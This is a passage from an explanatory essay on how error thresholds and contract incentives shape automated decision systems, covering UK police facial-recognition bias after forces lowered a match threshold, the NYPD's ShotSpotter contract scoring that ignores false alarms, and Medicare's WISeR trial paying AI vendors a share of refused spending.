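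To see what each step costs, imagine 1,000 searches like the laboratory's, with the person in the gallery in half of them:

| Change in threshold | True matches lost | False matches avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 1.5 | 97.5 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 2.5 | 52 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 27.5 | 1 |

The first two steps add few missed matches for each false match they prevent. The step to 0.85 is worth taking if a false match does at least 64% as much harm as a missed one (8/12.5). The last step is worth taking only if a false match is more than 27 times as bad. On these figures, most people would probably choose 0.80 or 0.85.

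But the National Physical Laboratory tested with sharp photographs in which faces were a good size, whereas a still from a security camera may be blurred and the face in it small. Poor images change the scores, and the laboratory warns that police may have to adjust the threshold to suit them.

The other difference is that the police database is about 105 times as large as the laboratory's, so each search has far more chances to return a lookalike. If every comparison carried the same small, independent risk of error, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% in the full database. This calculation overstates the effect because errors cluster on certain faces, but a threshold that gave no false matches in the laboratory could still give some in police use.

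### Raised one month, lowered the next

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, is the main account of what the police did with the results. The reporters saw documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, through which chief constables coordinate policy. After police chiefs heard about the bias in September 2024, the council ordered forces to raise the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of "investigative leads", and the council reversed its order the following month.

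The council wrote down the trade-off, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency left no comparable statement of what it was giving up. According to the council's documents, the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" across race, age and sex, but had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". The documents also include the forces' complaint that a once effective tactic now gave results of limited benefit. However, the passages that Wilding and Boffey quote contain no estimate of how many true matches the higher threshold lost, or how many people the lower one would wrongly bring to an officer's attention.

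The record also stayed inside the police and the Home Office for more than a year. The government published the laboratory's report on December 4, 2025. The next day the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, said it had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing given the office's "regular engagement" with the Home Office and police bodies. At 25,000 searches a month, forces would have run about 350,000 searches between the reversal and the report's publication.

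Four of the officials who oversee local forces made a similar complaint in a statement from the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025). They said that people had known about the failures for some time without telling the affected communities or leading organisations in the field. They accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but said this was "more by luck than design".

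The choice of threshold remained undisclosed after publication. The government's *Summary* mentions neither the increase nor the reversal. It attributes the bias to "a limited set of circumstances" and says that, at the police setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the gallery. In the laboratory's figures, that rate is consistent with a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps between groups appear. The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what the setting was.

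Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups, according to Wilding and Boffey. In May 2023 Tony Mansfield, a scientist at the laboratory, explained to members of Parliament the threshold's role in live face recognition at the Metropolitan Police, which uses a different company's software. He said the software starts to show a bias against Black people when it is run at "low and easy thresholds", but he believed that the police did not use such thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*.

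### What the fall from 56% to 14% leaves open

The forces' complaint treats every returned candidate as a lead, but a wrong face is a lead only in the sense that somebody has to follow it up. Out of every 100 searches, 42 stopped returning anyone. Those 42 could have been mostly true matches or mostly false ones. Here are two invented cases that both fit the council's figures:

| Per 100 searches | Case 1 | Case 2 |
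|---|---|---|
| Person is in the database | 15 | 50 |
| Lower threshold: right person returned | 15 | 45 |
| Lower threshold: only wrong people returned | 41 | 11 |
| Higher threshold: right person returned | 14 | 14 |
| True matches lost by raising the threshold | 1 | 31 |
| False matches avoided by raising it | 41 | 11 |

In the first case, the council went back to accepting 41 false matches to recover one true match. In the second, it accepted 11 false matches to recover 31 true ones, and many people would agree with that decision.

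The laboratory's results support the first case, since the software kept 92% of its true matches even at a threshold of 0.90. Poor images make the second more likely, because they lower the scores of true matches too. Other factors can also affect the figure. Just 2% of Police Scotland's searches found a potential match, and a report there drew attention to inadequate custody photographs, according to BBC News' *Custody photos 'too poor' for facial recognition software*.

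The police could have settled the question by taking a few hundred old searches in which investigators had since identified the person, running them at both thresholds and counting how many correct identifications disappeared. Nobody has published such a comparison. Without one, the forces had evidence that they were getting fewer names, but no measure of how many offenders they were failing to find.

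### Leads, human checks and unequal suspicion

There is a stronger case for the lower threshold than the forces made in their complaint. A false match does little harm if a trained operator compares the two faces and rejects it, but a missed match can leave a rapist unidentified. In one Scottish case, a tourist had been sexually assaulted, and police identified the man responsible by matching his picture on a messaging app to a custody photograph more than 20 years old. When a false match does much less harm than a missed one, the threshold formula gives a low threshold.

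Protection against wrong matches then depends on the human check. The Home Office points out that people take part at every step and that no decision rests on the software alone. But the National Physical Laboratory did not test whether operators catch the software's mistakes. Their task is also hard, because the software picks out the faces most like the probe from millions of others. If operators rejected nine out of ten wrong candidates from every group, the rates at 0.80 would fall to about 1% for Black women and 0.01% for white women, but the ratio between them would not change.

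In November 2026, the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that the check was weaker in practice than on paper. The Home Office had asked it to examine how forces used these searches. Some investigators did not know that a result was intelligence and not evidence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. In a small number of cases, officers' reliance on a match led to "inappropriate investigative action".

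The council's documents recorded that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match, and inspectors found that police did not always log their searches. Someone who became a suspect through an unlogged search would have trouble proving that.

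Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, objected to the reversal, telling Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". That is unfair if the forces really lost many true matches, since catching violent offenders is more than a convenience. But the people who benefit from a low threshold are mostly not the people who bear its risks, and those risks fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

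The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would appear in false matches if the probes had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. This table compares its results at a threshold of 0.70 with each group's share of the arrests:

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of false top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
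| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Asian men would make up 7% of the people the police were looking for and 27% of the people wrongly returned. Some of this gap comes from the test's evenly divided gallery, which held far more Asian and Black faces, relative to white ones, than the arrest figures would suggest, so the real skew may be smaller. The laboratory also found that the mix of people in the probes could affect who appeared in the results more than the algorithm's bias did. If a force searches mostly for young Black men, most of the people returned will be young Black men at any threshold.

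Better images would reduce the conflict between generating leads and limiting bias. The inspectors found users uploading probe images that were blurred or showed several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Rejecting these images would have recovered some leads without lowering the threshold. A newer version of the software might also have helped. The police were using version 5.5 when Cognitec was selling 5.9. Cognitec told Biometric Update, in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that its upgrades had significantly reduced bias, though this is the supplier's own assessment.

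### The replacement from Idemia

The Home Office chose a different supplier, Idemia, for a new national face-matching service. It held an open competition and judged bidders partly on their algorithms' accuracy in its own tests, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia evaluation.

The National Physical Laboratory tested Idemia's algorithm, also a learned model, on the same volunteers for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). The software ranked the right person first in all 3,513 searches. True matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922, on a different scale from Cognitec's, and the highest score for a wrong face was 3,051. Any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 therefore produced no errors for any group.

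Outside that range, the trade-off returned in a milder form. At a setting where 2% of Idemia's searches gave a false match, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women, a difference that could have been due to chance. At Cognitec's nearest setting, where 2.7% of searches gave a false match, the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. At a threshold high enough that Idemia missed 5% of true matches overall, it missed 9.8% for Black women and 4.7% for Black men, a statistically significant difference.

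This is a large improvement, and it shows that part of the conflict between leads and fairness came from the software the police had bought. But the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 was measured with good photographs and a small gallery. With blurred images and 19 million faces, the two ranges may well overlap, and someone will again have to decide which errors to accept. The *Summary* says later changes to the settings are for the police to decide, "as a matter of operational policy". The chiefs' council could therefore change Idemia's threshold, as it did Cognitec's.

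In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational testing of the new algorithm early in 2026. By November 2026 it was promising in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start using the algorithm "from next year". The announcement describes the algorithm as "without bias", a stronger claim than the laboratory's finding of no variation at certain settings.

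In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to run a search before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Forces ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp. That percentage may not be comparable with the council's 56%, but there is no sign in it that the police have gone back to a setting at which only one search in seven returns a possible match.

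The government now plans to legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and duties for the police and an independent oversight body. The new body could ask a court to bar a force that broke the rules from using the technology. The framework would also require independent testing for bias by age, sex and race. The November announcement doesn't mention thresholds. A testing requirement alone would not have prevented the police from choosing the more biased setting in 2024, because they already had the results of an independent test.

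William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but listed what they leave undefined. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks how national technical and operational standards will emerge, and who will judge whether a particular use of the technology is effective and acceptable.

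## New York: a gunshot-detection contract that leaves out false alarms

The New York City Police Department (NYPD) uses a gunshot-detection system called ShotSpotter. The supplier's employees decide how sure they must be that a noise was a gunshot before they alert the police, whereas British police chiefs chose the match threshold for their own face searches. The contract's performance standard penalises missed shootings but not false alarms, which gives the employees a reason not to be too strict.

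### From a loud noise to a patrol car

ShotSpotter uses more than 2,000 microphones, most of them high above the street. According to the NYPD's policy on the system, *ShotSpotter* (2026), when at least three sensors pick up a sudden, sharp sound, they send its time, its location and a short recording to the company's review centre. Software classifies the sound and can dismiss it automatically. If it doesn't, an employee listens to the recording, examines the waveform and the number of sensors that responded, and confirms or changes the classification. The company aims to finish this in under 60 seconds.

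Reviewers dismiss most sounds. If a reviewer decides that a sound was gunfire, the company alerts the NYPD's operations staff, and a dispatcher sends a patrol car. Officers then look for shell casings, damage, witnesses and victims.

The NYPD has not made clear whether the classifier is a learned model. Its draft policy stated that ShotSpotter used no artificial intelligence or machine learning. The department deleted this claim after a public comment pointed out that the industry has no standard definition of either term.

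The main source on the contract is the *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) by the NYC Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog. The NYPD signed its first agreement in 2014, for about 15 square miles, and later expanded coverage to 90 square miles across all five boroughs. It paid the vendor, now called SoundThinking, $45.4 million between August 2014 and June 2023. A three-year renewal in 2021 added $22 million to the contract, or roughly $81,000 per square mile per year.

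### What the contract counts

The 2021 renewal introduced a performance standard, which took effect in March 2022. ShotSpotter must detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the coverage area and locate it to within 25 metres. Guns with silencers and small-calibre rounds don't count. As written, this is a requirement for recall, the share of real cases that a system finds. But the company and the police check it with a different formula:

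alerts / (alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

A "missed incident" is a confirmed shooting that the sensors did not detect. The contract uses "false negative" more narrowly than usual, to mean a shooting that the sensors detected but the software or a reviewer dismissed. Both are false negatives in the usual sense, because the police got no alert.

Recall is calculated using only the alerts that were for real gunfire. The contract's formula counts every alert, so a firework that a reviewer mistakes for a gunshot raises the score as much as a correctly detected shooting does. The formula also counts a miss against the company only if the police know that a shooting took place, while an alert counts in the company's favour without any confirmation.

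If a borough scores below 90% in at least two months of a quarter, the company owes the NYPD a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. Otherwise the police pay a flat subscription, unlike Medicare in the next case, which pays its AI vendors by results. The credit is small. Even if a borough failed every quarter, the company would lose only eight weeks of fees, about 15% of that borough's annual total.

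### Manhattan in February 2022

ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan in February 2022. It also had 25 missed incidents and 5 false negatives, so its score was

105 / (105 + 25 + 5) = 78%

To see how many more alerts would have brought the score up to 90%, call the number *x*:

(105 + *x*) / (135 + *x*) = 0.9

This gives *x* = 165. Even if all of those 165 alerts had been for fireworks, the score would have reached 90% with the same 30 shootings still missed. The company meets the target whenever it sends at least nine alerts, true or false, for every shooting it misses.

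The February score had no financial consequence because the target did not yet apply, but it was in force by September. Manhattan scored 84% in July, 90% in August and 88% in September, and the NYPD deducted a credit for that quarter. September's score came from 146 alerts and 19 shootings that produced no alert. With 25 more alerts, fewer than one a day, the company would have reached 90% and avoided the credit.

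The NYC Comptroller's audit summary sheet, *NYPD's Oversight of ShotSpotter Technology* (2024), says that the target gives the company a "strong incentive to over-report" and lists over-reporting of loud noises as a result of the standard. The auditors do not allege, however, that the company padded its alerts to meet the target.

The evidence for that is mixed. The company accepted credits for two quarters of 2022, and told the auditors that it had moved and replaced sensors in Harlem to improve its results. The share of confirmed alerts was also low long before the target existed. Brooklyn Defender Services (BDS), a public defenders' office that wants the city to drop ShotSpotter, obtained police records of 75,266 alerts between March 2015 and August 2024. Police confirmed 16.57% of them, and BDS found that the rate was low throughout.

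On the other hand, every borough scored above 90% in the first half of 2023, while police confirmed a smaller share of alerts than in the two months of 2022 that the auditors sampled. This fits Goodhart's law, but it could also reflect the season or a fall in shootings. A better test would be whether reviewers dismissed a smaller share of sounds after March 2022, but the audit has no figures on that.

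### What the auditors found

The auditors compared ShotSpotter alerts with police records for eight months in 2022 and 2023. Police had confirmed between 8% and 20% of each month's alerts as shootings, and 1,055 of the 8,317 alerts overall (13%). For June 2023, the NYC Comptroller gives a fuller breakdown:

| Result of the police response | Alerts | Share | Average investigation | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
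| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | Not given | Not given |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes | 411 hours |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes | 16 hours |

The 427 hours spent on unconfirmed and unfounded alerts equal about 36 twelve-hour shifts, or twice that if two officers went to each scene. The hours are approximate because officers don't always leave at the recorded closing time. The NYPD points out that it pays no overtime for these alerts because officers already on patrol handle them.

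The standard is also an unreliable check on missed shootings. With 940 alerts in June, ShotSpotter could have missed 104 of 226 confirmed shootings, detecting only 54%, and still met the contract's 90% standard. The true figure was probably higher, since every borough scored above 90%.

Evidence from Chicago, whose contract also had a 90% target, suggests that the problem is real. Type Investigations and the South Side Weekly checked outdoor shootings that police had recorded between January 2023 and August 2024 for any alert within half a mile and one hour, a much looser test than the contract's. About 78% of the shootings had one, and the share did not reach 90% in any month. The shootings without an alert included at least 180 homicides, more than 600 non-fatal shootings and more than 400 cases of reckless gunfire.

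ShotSpotter sent Chicago police more than 70,000 alerts in those 20 months. With that many alerts and about 1,200 missed shootings, it would score 98% under New York's formula. SoundThinking called the journalists' data selective and misleading, and said that Chicago police had never found the company in breach of its commitments. If Chicago scored the company as New York does, ShotSpotter could have missed all the shootings the journalists counted and still met the terms of its contract.

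### Unconfirmed alerts and false alarms

The NYPD rejects confirmed shootings as a measure of performance because its records include only what officers found on their first visit, and a victim or a video may turn up later. SoundThinking adds in *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller's Report* that people who fire guns leave the scene and often pick up their casings.

An "unconfirmed" alert is not necessarily false. In June 2023 officers established that 47 alerts were unfounded and 122 were shootings, and left the rest unconfirmed. The share of alerts triggered by real gunfire could therefore have been anywhere from 13% to 95%. Brad Lander, then the comptroller, later ignored this uncertainty when he said in the NYC Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) that false positives sent officers out to car backfires and other loud noises "nearly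 87 percent of the time".

Still, the audit contains enough data to test the police reply. The NYPD counts an alert as confirmed if officers find physical evidence, a victim, a witness or a video, or if somebody calls 911 to report the shooting. In June, people called 911 about 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings, and the police confirmed the remaining 33 through other evidence.

If all 771 unconfirmed alerts were also for gunfire, there would have been 893 shootings. People would have reported 10% of them to 911, and police would have found evidence of only 4% of the other 804. That seems very low for officers who usually arrive within about four minutes and have a precise location. If half of the unconfirmed alerts were for gunfire, police would still have found evidence of only 8% of the unreported shootings. Residents who often hear gunfire may not bother to call, and a casing is easy to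 miss in the dark, so some of these alerts were surely real, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were.

BDS found that alerts rose by 200–250% around July 4 and by 175–375% around New Year's Eve, while the share that police confirmed fell. Reviewers mistaking fireworks for gunfire would explain this more simply than celebratory gunfire, though some people do fire guns into the air on those nights, and those shots leave no victims.

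The NYPD also argues that ShotSpotter helps victims by getting officers to the scene sooner. The NYC Comptroller's auditors compared only reports of outdoor gunfire and found that officers arrived 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after a ShotSpotter alert (3 minutes 50 seconds) than after a 911 call (5 minutes 28 seconds). Public data appeared to show a gain of about five minutes, but that comparison included 911 calls about robberies and other emergencies.

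The police object, fairly, that this leaves out the time before a witness dials. But the auditors' figures also leave out the 43 seconds that ShotSpotter took, on average, to send an alert. Counting from the gunshot, officers arrived after 4 minutes 33 seconds with ShotSpotter. If a witness dialled one minute after the shot, officers would arrive after 6 minutes 28 seconds, nearly two minutes later than with ShotSpotter. ShotSpotter would save five minutes only if the average caller waited just over four minutes before dialling.

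A better argument for the system is that it detected 33 confirmed shootings that nobody reported to 911. For most of these, the alert was probably the only reason officers came. Assuming one officer went to each scene, police spent about 13 hours on fruitless investigations for every such shooting they found, which many people would accept. By the threshold formula from the benefits example, even if only 13% of alerts are real, responding to all of them is worthwhile as long as a needless response does less than about 15% of the harm of missing a shooting.

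Besides taking half an hour of an officer's time, a needless response makes residents deal with officers who expect to find someone with a gun. BDS calculated that Black New Yorkers live in precincts with 93% more unconfirmed alerts than the city average, while white and Asian residents live in precincts with 50% fewer. The auditors found that the sensors were generally in the areas with the most shootings, so many of the residents exposed to needless responses also stand to benefit from faster responses to real shootings. The NYPD could reasonably decide that the benefit outweighs the harm, but the contract doesn't require it to estimate the harm.

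### A standard that counts both kinds of error

The NYPD told the auditors that it was open to a better calculation but had not received one. According to Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits*, Lander did suggest a penalty in an interview: a lower fee if, say, more than half of all alerts did not relate to a confirmed shooting. To avoid this penalty in June 2023, the company would have had to withhold 696 of the 818 alerts that police did not confirm, while still sending all 122 that they did. By itself, the penalty would push reviewers to dismiss doubtful sounds, including some real shootings.

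A standard could instead give penalty points for both kinds of error:

penalty points = *w* × (confirmed shootings with no alert) + (alerts still unconfirmed after 30 days)

The weight *w* is the number of needless responses that the police would accept to avoid missing one shooting. This example uses *w* = 10. The audit doesn't give the number of confirmed alerts for Manhattan in February 2022, so the table is calculated as if 20% of alerts were confirmed, the top of the auditors' range. The second and third rows are invented alternatives.

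| | Alerts | Shootings missed | Unconfirmed alerts | Contract score | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual alerts and misses | 105 | 30 | 84 | 78% | 384 |
| 165 more alerts, all false | 270 | 30 | 249 | 90% | 549 |
| 30 more alerts, 10 for shootings it had missed | 135 | 20 | 104 | 87% | 304 |

Under the current contract, the company would meet the target with 165 false alarms but fail if it found ten more shootings. Penalty points would rank these two outcomes the other way round. With *w* = 10, reviewers would have a reason to report a sound only if the chance that it is a gunshot exceeds 1/11, or about 9%, because only then does an extra alert reduce the expected penalty.

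The credit could then grow with the number of points above an agreed level. The contract should also keep a minimum for recall by requiring ShotSpotter to have sent alerts for at least 90% of the shootings that police learned about in some other way, such as from a 911 call or a hospital. Extra false alarms could not raise recall measured this way.

The city would need several records that it doesn't have or doesn't use for this purpose:

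- **The final result of each alert.** The NYPD records what officers found at first, but doesn't track whether later evidence confirmed a shooting.
- **A full count of missed shootings.** At present the company learns of a miss when the police report it. Someone independent could match alerts against 911 calls, hospital cases and police reports.
- **Times from the shot to the end of the response.** The auditors had to match two sets of police records by hand to estimate the hours.
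- **A sample of the sounds that reviewers dismissed.** Under the NYPD's policy, only audio of confirmed gunfire is kept for more than 24 hours. Outside reviewers would need longer access to some of the rest, with limits to protect privacy.

SoundThinking could object that its fee would depend on how carefully officers searched. The city could partly answer this with a controlled test, in which it fires guns and sets off fireworks at known times and places and records which sounds produce an alert. The test would measure both missed gunshots and false alarms without relying on what officers found, though it could not reproduce every street and every kind of noise.

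### The contract since the audit

The auditors advised the NYPD not to renew the contract, which was due to expire in December 2024, without a more thorough evaluation. The NYPD replied that non-renewal might endanger the public, and went ahead with the renewal. On February 5, 2025, Comptroller Lander declined to register it. His office objected to an option for a fourth year, which city rules did not allow, and to changed terms that lacked the required legal approval. It said the audit had played no part in the decision, because it can refuse registration only on procedural grounds.

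SoundThinking replied that the NYPD had asked for the extra year and that the problem was an "easily reconcilable technicality". On February 18, it announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million (SoundThinking, 2025). Earlier that month, the company had said the proposed renewal kept the performance criteria and financial penalties. TipRanks' *SoundThinking renews partnership with NYPD for use of ShotSpotter* reports that the company must still maintain a 90% accuracy rate. Neither account mentions a penalty for false alarms.

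The city proposed no cuts to the agreement in its fiscal 2027 budget plan, according to MarketBeat's account of a company investor call. In its February 2026 policy, the NYPD credits ShotSpotter with faster responses and better evidence but gives no confirmation rate. The three-year term the city originally planned runs until December 2027.

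## Medicare: paying AI vendors a share of the spending they avert

A Medicare trial that began in January 2026 ties its suppliers' fees almost entirely to results, unlike New York's gunshot-detection contract. Six companies use AI to review requests for treatment, and each earns a share of the spending its refusals prevent. The payment terms are therefore part of the objective, alongside the coverage rules the companies are supposed to apply.

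Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, doctors and hospitals usually treat a patient first and then send a claim to a regional contractor, which pays or denies it. *Prior authorisation* means that the insurer pays for a treatment only if it has approved it in advance. Private insurers, including those that run Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, use it routinely. In 2023 it applied to less than 1% of traditional Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' services, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

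### What the trial covers and who decides

The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model runs until the end of 2031 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It started with 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators, fusion of the neck vertebrae, knee arthroscopy for arthritis, and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the model, chose services that had published coverage rules, could harm patients if misused, and in some cases had a history of fraud. It left out emergency care. About 207,500 people in the six states received at least one of the services in 2024, according to *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group.

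CMS invited companies to apply by July 25, 2025, rather than buying software at a fixed price. In November it announced the six it had chosen, one for each state: Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the companies had to show that they could apply Medicare's coverage rules, had used such technology for other insurers, and had suitable clinical staff. GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, notes that the "novel payment approach" replaced an ordinary acquisition. It also notes that Medicare's regular contractors are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing from a refusal.

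A doctor who wants to implant a stimulator can ask for approval first or operate and then submit the claim. If the doctor operates first, the regional contractor holds the claim while the vendor requests and reviews medical records. Either way, the vendor checks the case against Medicare's existing rules, which it cannot change. Software may approve a request by itself, and CMS wants it to do so wherever possible. A licensed clinician working for the vendor must review every refusal.

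The public knows little about the software. CMS lets vendors use learned models or hand-written decision logic. Innovaccer told Ohio doctors that it used several AI tools and had tuned them to find specific information in patients' charts, according to slides in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). Although Medicare wrote the rules, a vendor's choices about such a tool affect who gets approved, because approval depends partly on how readily the tool finds the evidence for a treatment.

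### The payment formula

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the calculation, which comes to this for each refusal that qualifies:

payment = *S* × (1 − *d*) × 25% × *q*

*S* is the averted spending. When a vendor refuses a request made before treatment, nobody knows what the bill would have been, so CMS uses a regional benchmark. This is the average that Medicare recently paid in that state for a visit that included the service, updated to current prices and excluding the patient's share. When the vendor refuses a claim for treatment already given, *S* is what Medicare would have paid on that claim.

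The discount, *d*, is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's contractors in the state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because Medicare would have saved that money without the vendors. The quality multiplier, *q*, depends on the percentage of available points that a vendor earns for accuracy, timeliness and other measures.

CMS amended the payment method on December 23, 2025, nine days before the trial began. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that sued for records about the trial, wrote in an early account of the lawsuit that vendors could receive up to 20% of the savings. The current guide gives 25%. The amendment may have raised the rate, but the guide's version history lists the amendment but not what it changed.

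Take one refused request for a nerve stimulator. KFF calculated from Medicare claims that Medicare paid an average of $17,200 for a visit that included a stimulator service in 2024, which is close to what the benchmark measures. The guide gives no values for the discount, so suppose it is 10%. The averted spending falls to $15,480, and a quarter of that is $3,870. The quality score then changes the payment as follows:

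| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment for the refusal | Lost to poor quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $3,870 | $0 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $3,677 | $194 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $3,483 | $387 |

A vendor that earned no quality points at all would still keep 90% of its fee.

Prices matter much more. In 2024 Medicare paid an average of $1,470 per square centimetre for skin substitutes, and in 2026 it cut the rate for most of them to $127.28. Before subtracting the discount and the patient's share, a quarter of the price of a 20-square-centimetre graft fell from $7,350 to about $636. This national price cut had nothing to do with the vendors, but it removed most of what they could earn by refusing the most expensive service on the list.

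### What a vendor earns from each decision

The vendor bears the cost of its reviews. Suppose that having a clinician confirm a refusal costs $100, and that handling each resubmission or appeal costs $200. Both figures are invented. Leaving out the initial review, which the vendor has to do in any case, a stimulator request could end in several ways:

| Outcome | Payment | Extra cost | Gain or loss |
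|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Correctly refused, and the refusal stands | $3,870 | $100 | +$3,770 |
| Wrongly refused, and the doctor gives up | $3,870 | $100 | +$3,770 |
| Wrongly refused, then approved on resubmission | $0 | $300 | −$300 |
| Wrongly refused, then reversed on appeal | $0 | $300 | −$300 |
| Refused, then refused again on two resubmissions | $3,870 | $500 | +$3,370 |

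The formula pays the same for a correct refusal as for a wrong one that nobody overturns. If *r* is the chance that a wrong refusal is reversed, the vendor gains on average whenever

(1 − *r*) × $3,770 > *r* × $300

which is true for any *r* below about 93%. If half of all wrong refusals are reversed, each one still brings in $1,735 on average. In terms of the earlier threshold formula, the vendor would do best, on pay alone, to refuse every stimulator request, including those that its software is certain meet the rules.

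The incentive is much weaker for cheap services. Refusing a treatment with a $400 benchmark would earn the vendor $90, less than the assumed cost of the clinician, so the vendor would lose money even if the refusal were correct. Most patients who receive the services in the trial are treated for orthopaedic pain, and many of those treatments cost far less than a stimulator.

Reversals depend on doctors and patients taking further steps. A doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician in the relevant specialty. But only a denied claim can be formally appealed, so the doctor has to provide the treatment first and risk not being paid. A patient who goes without the stimulator has no claim to appeal. Doctors appeal few refusals in Medicare Advantage, though 67% of those appeals succeed, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization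 stands*. If doctors appealed one refusal in ten and won at that rate, appeals would reverse fewer than 7% of refusals. Resubmitting a request under WISeR is easier than appealing and should correct many more refusals.

The goal is to reduce wasteful care, and the formula uses refusals that aren't later reversed as a proxy. Even if the vendor is honest, these refusals may not reduce waste. A vendor may refuse a request because of a technical error or missing paperwork, and if the doctor doesn't try again, the refusal can still qualify for payment. The formula also doesn't subtract what Medicare spends on any treatment the patient has instead. If a patient is refused a stimulator and has back surgery instead, Medicare could pay the vendor for savings that didn't occur.

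### The objection and the agency's reply

Soon after CMS announced the trial in 2025, doctors' groups and members of Congress said they feared that paying vendors according to how much care they refused would keep patients from treatment they needed. Hospitals later complained of the paperwork. Becker's Hospital Review's *Democrats ramp up efforts to repeal Medicare prior authorization pilot* reports that the lawmakers who tried to end the trial in 2026 made the same argument about payment. EFF went further in a statement quoted by Courthouse News, saying the model created "perverse financial incentives" for companies to act against patients' interests.

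CMS responds in its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* that the payment terms discourage wrong refusals. Clinicians review each refusal, CMS audits the vendors' decisions, and vendors pay for every resubmission. A vendor receives one payment per patient for a given service, however many times it refuses that service, and loses the payment if the refusal is overturned. CMS can also withhold payment, demand a corrective action plan or remove a vendor from the trial.

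These are real safeguards, and the clinician's review also makes a refusal more expensive than an approval. But the clinicians work for the company that gains from the refusal, and EFF points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who check them. The limit of one payment also leaves room for repeat payments. The guide treats a request made at least 120 days after the original decision as a new one, so a vendor could be paid twice for a patient refused in January and again in June.

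The safeguards in the formula itself are too weak for expensive services. A vendor that fell from the top quality band to the bottom would still gain from wrong stimulator refusals as long as fewer than about 92% were reversed, compared with 93% in the top band. The multiplier also stops falling once the score is below 60%. If a vendor had 1,000 qualifying refusals and a top score, and its accuracy then fell to the bottom band, it would need only 112 more refusals of the same value to earn more than before. The score also combines accuracy with timeliness, so a vendor may be able to offset some wrong decisions by being fast. Unlike New York's standard, which ignored false alarms, CMS's formula counts wrong refusals, but it gives them little weight.

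CMS could change this by making a wrong refusal cost the vendor at least as much as it earns. For example, it could audit a random 10% of refusals and charge the vendor ten times the payment for each one that broke the coverage rules. The expected charge would then equal the payment, so the vendor would gain nothing from a wrong refusal even if no doctor challenged it. Vendors would probably approve more doubtful requests, including some for wasteful treatments, and CMS would have to decide how many of those to accept.

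Paying vendors a flat fee per review, much as Medicare pays its regular contractors for their costs, would remove the reward for refusing requests, but also any reward for looking hard for waste. Under the current design, Medicare at least owes nothing for a system that finds no waste. A month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that the company would approve every request until the software was ready. Those approvals earned it nothing under the formula. Michigan, by contrast, paid for its fraud system whether or not the findings were right.

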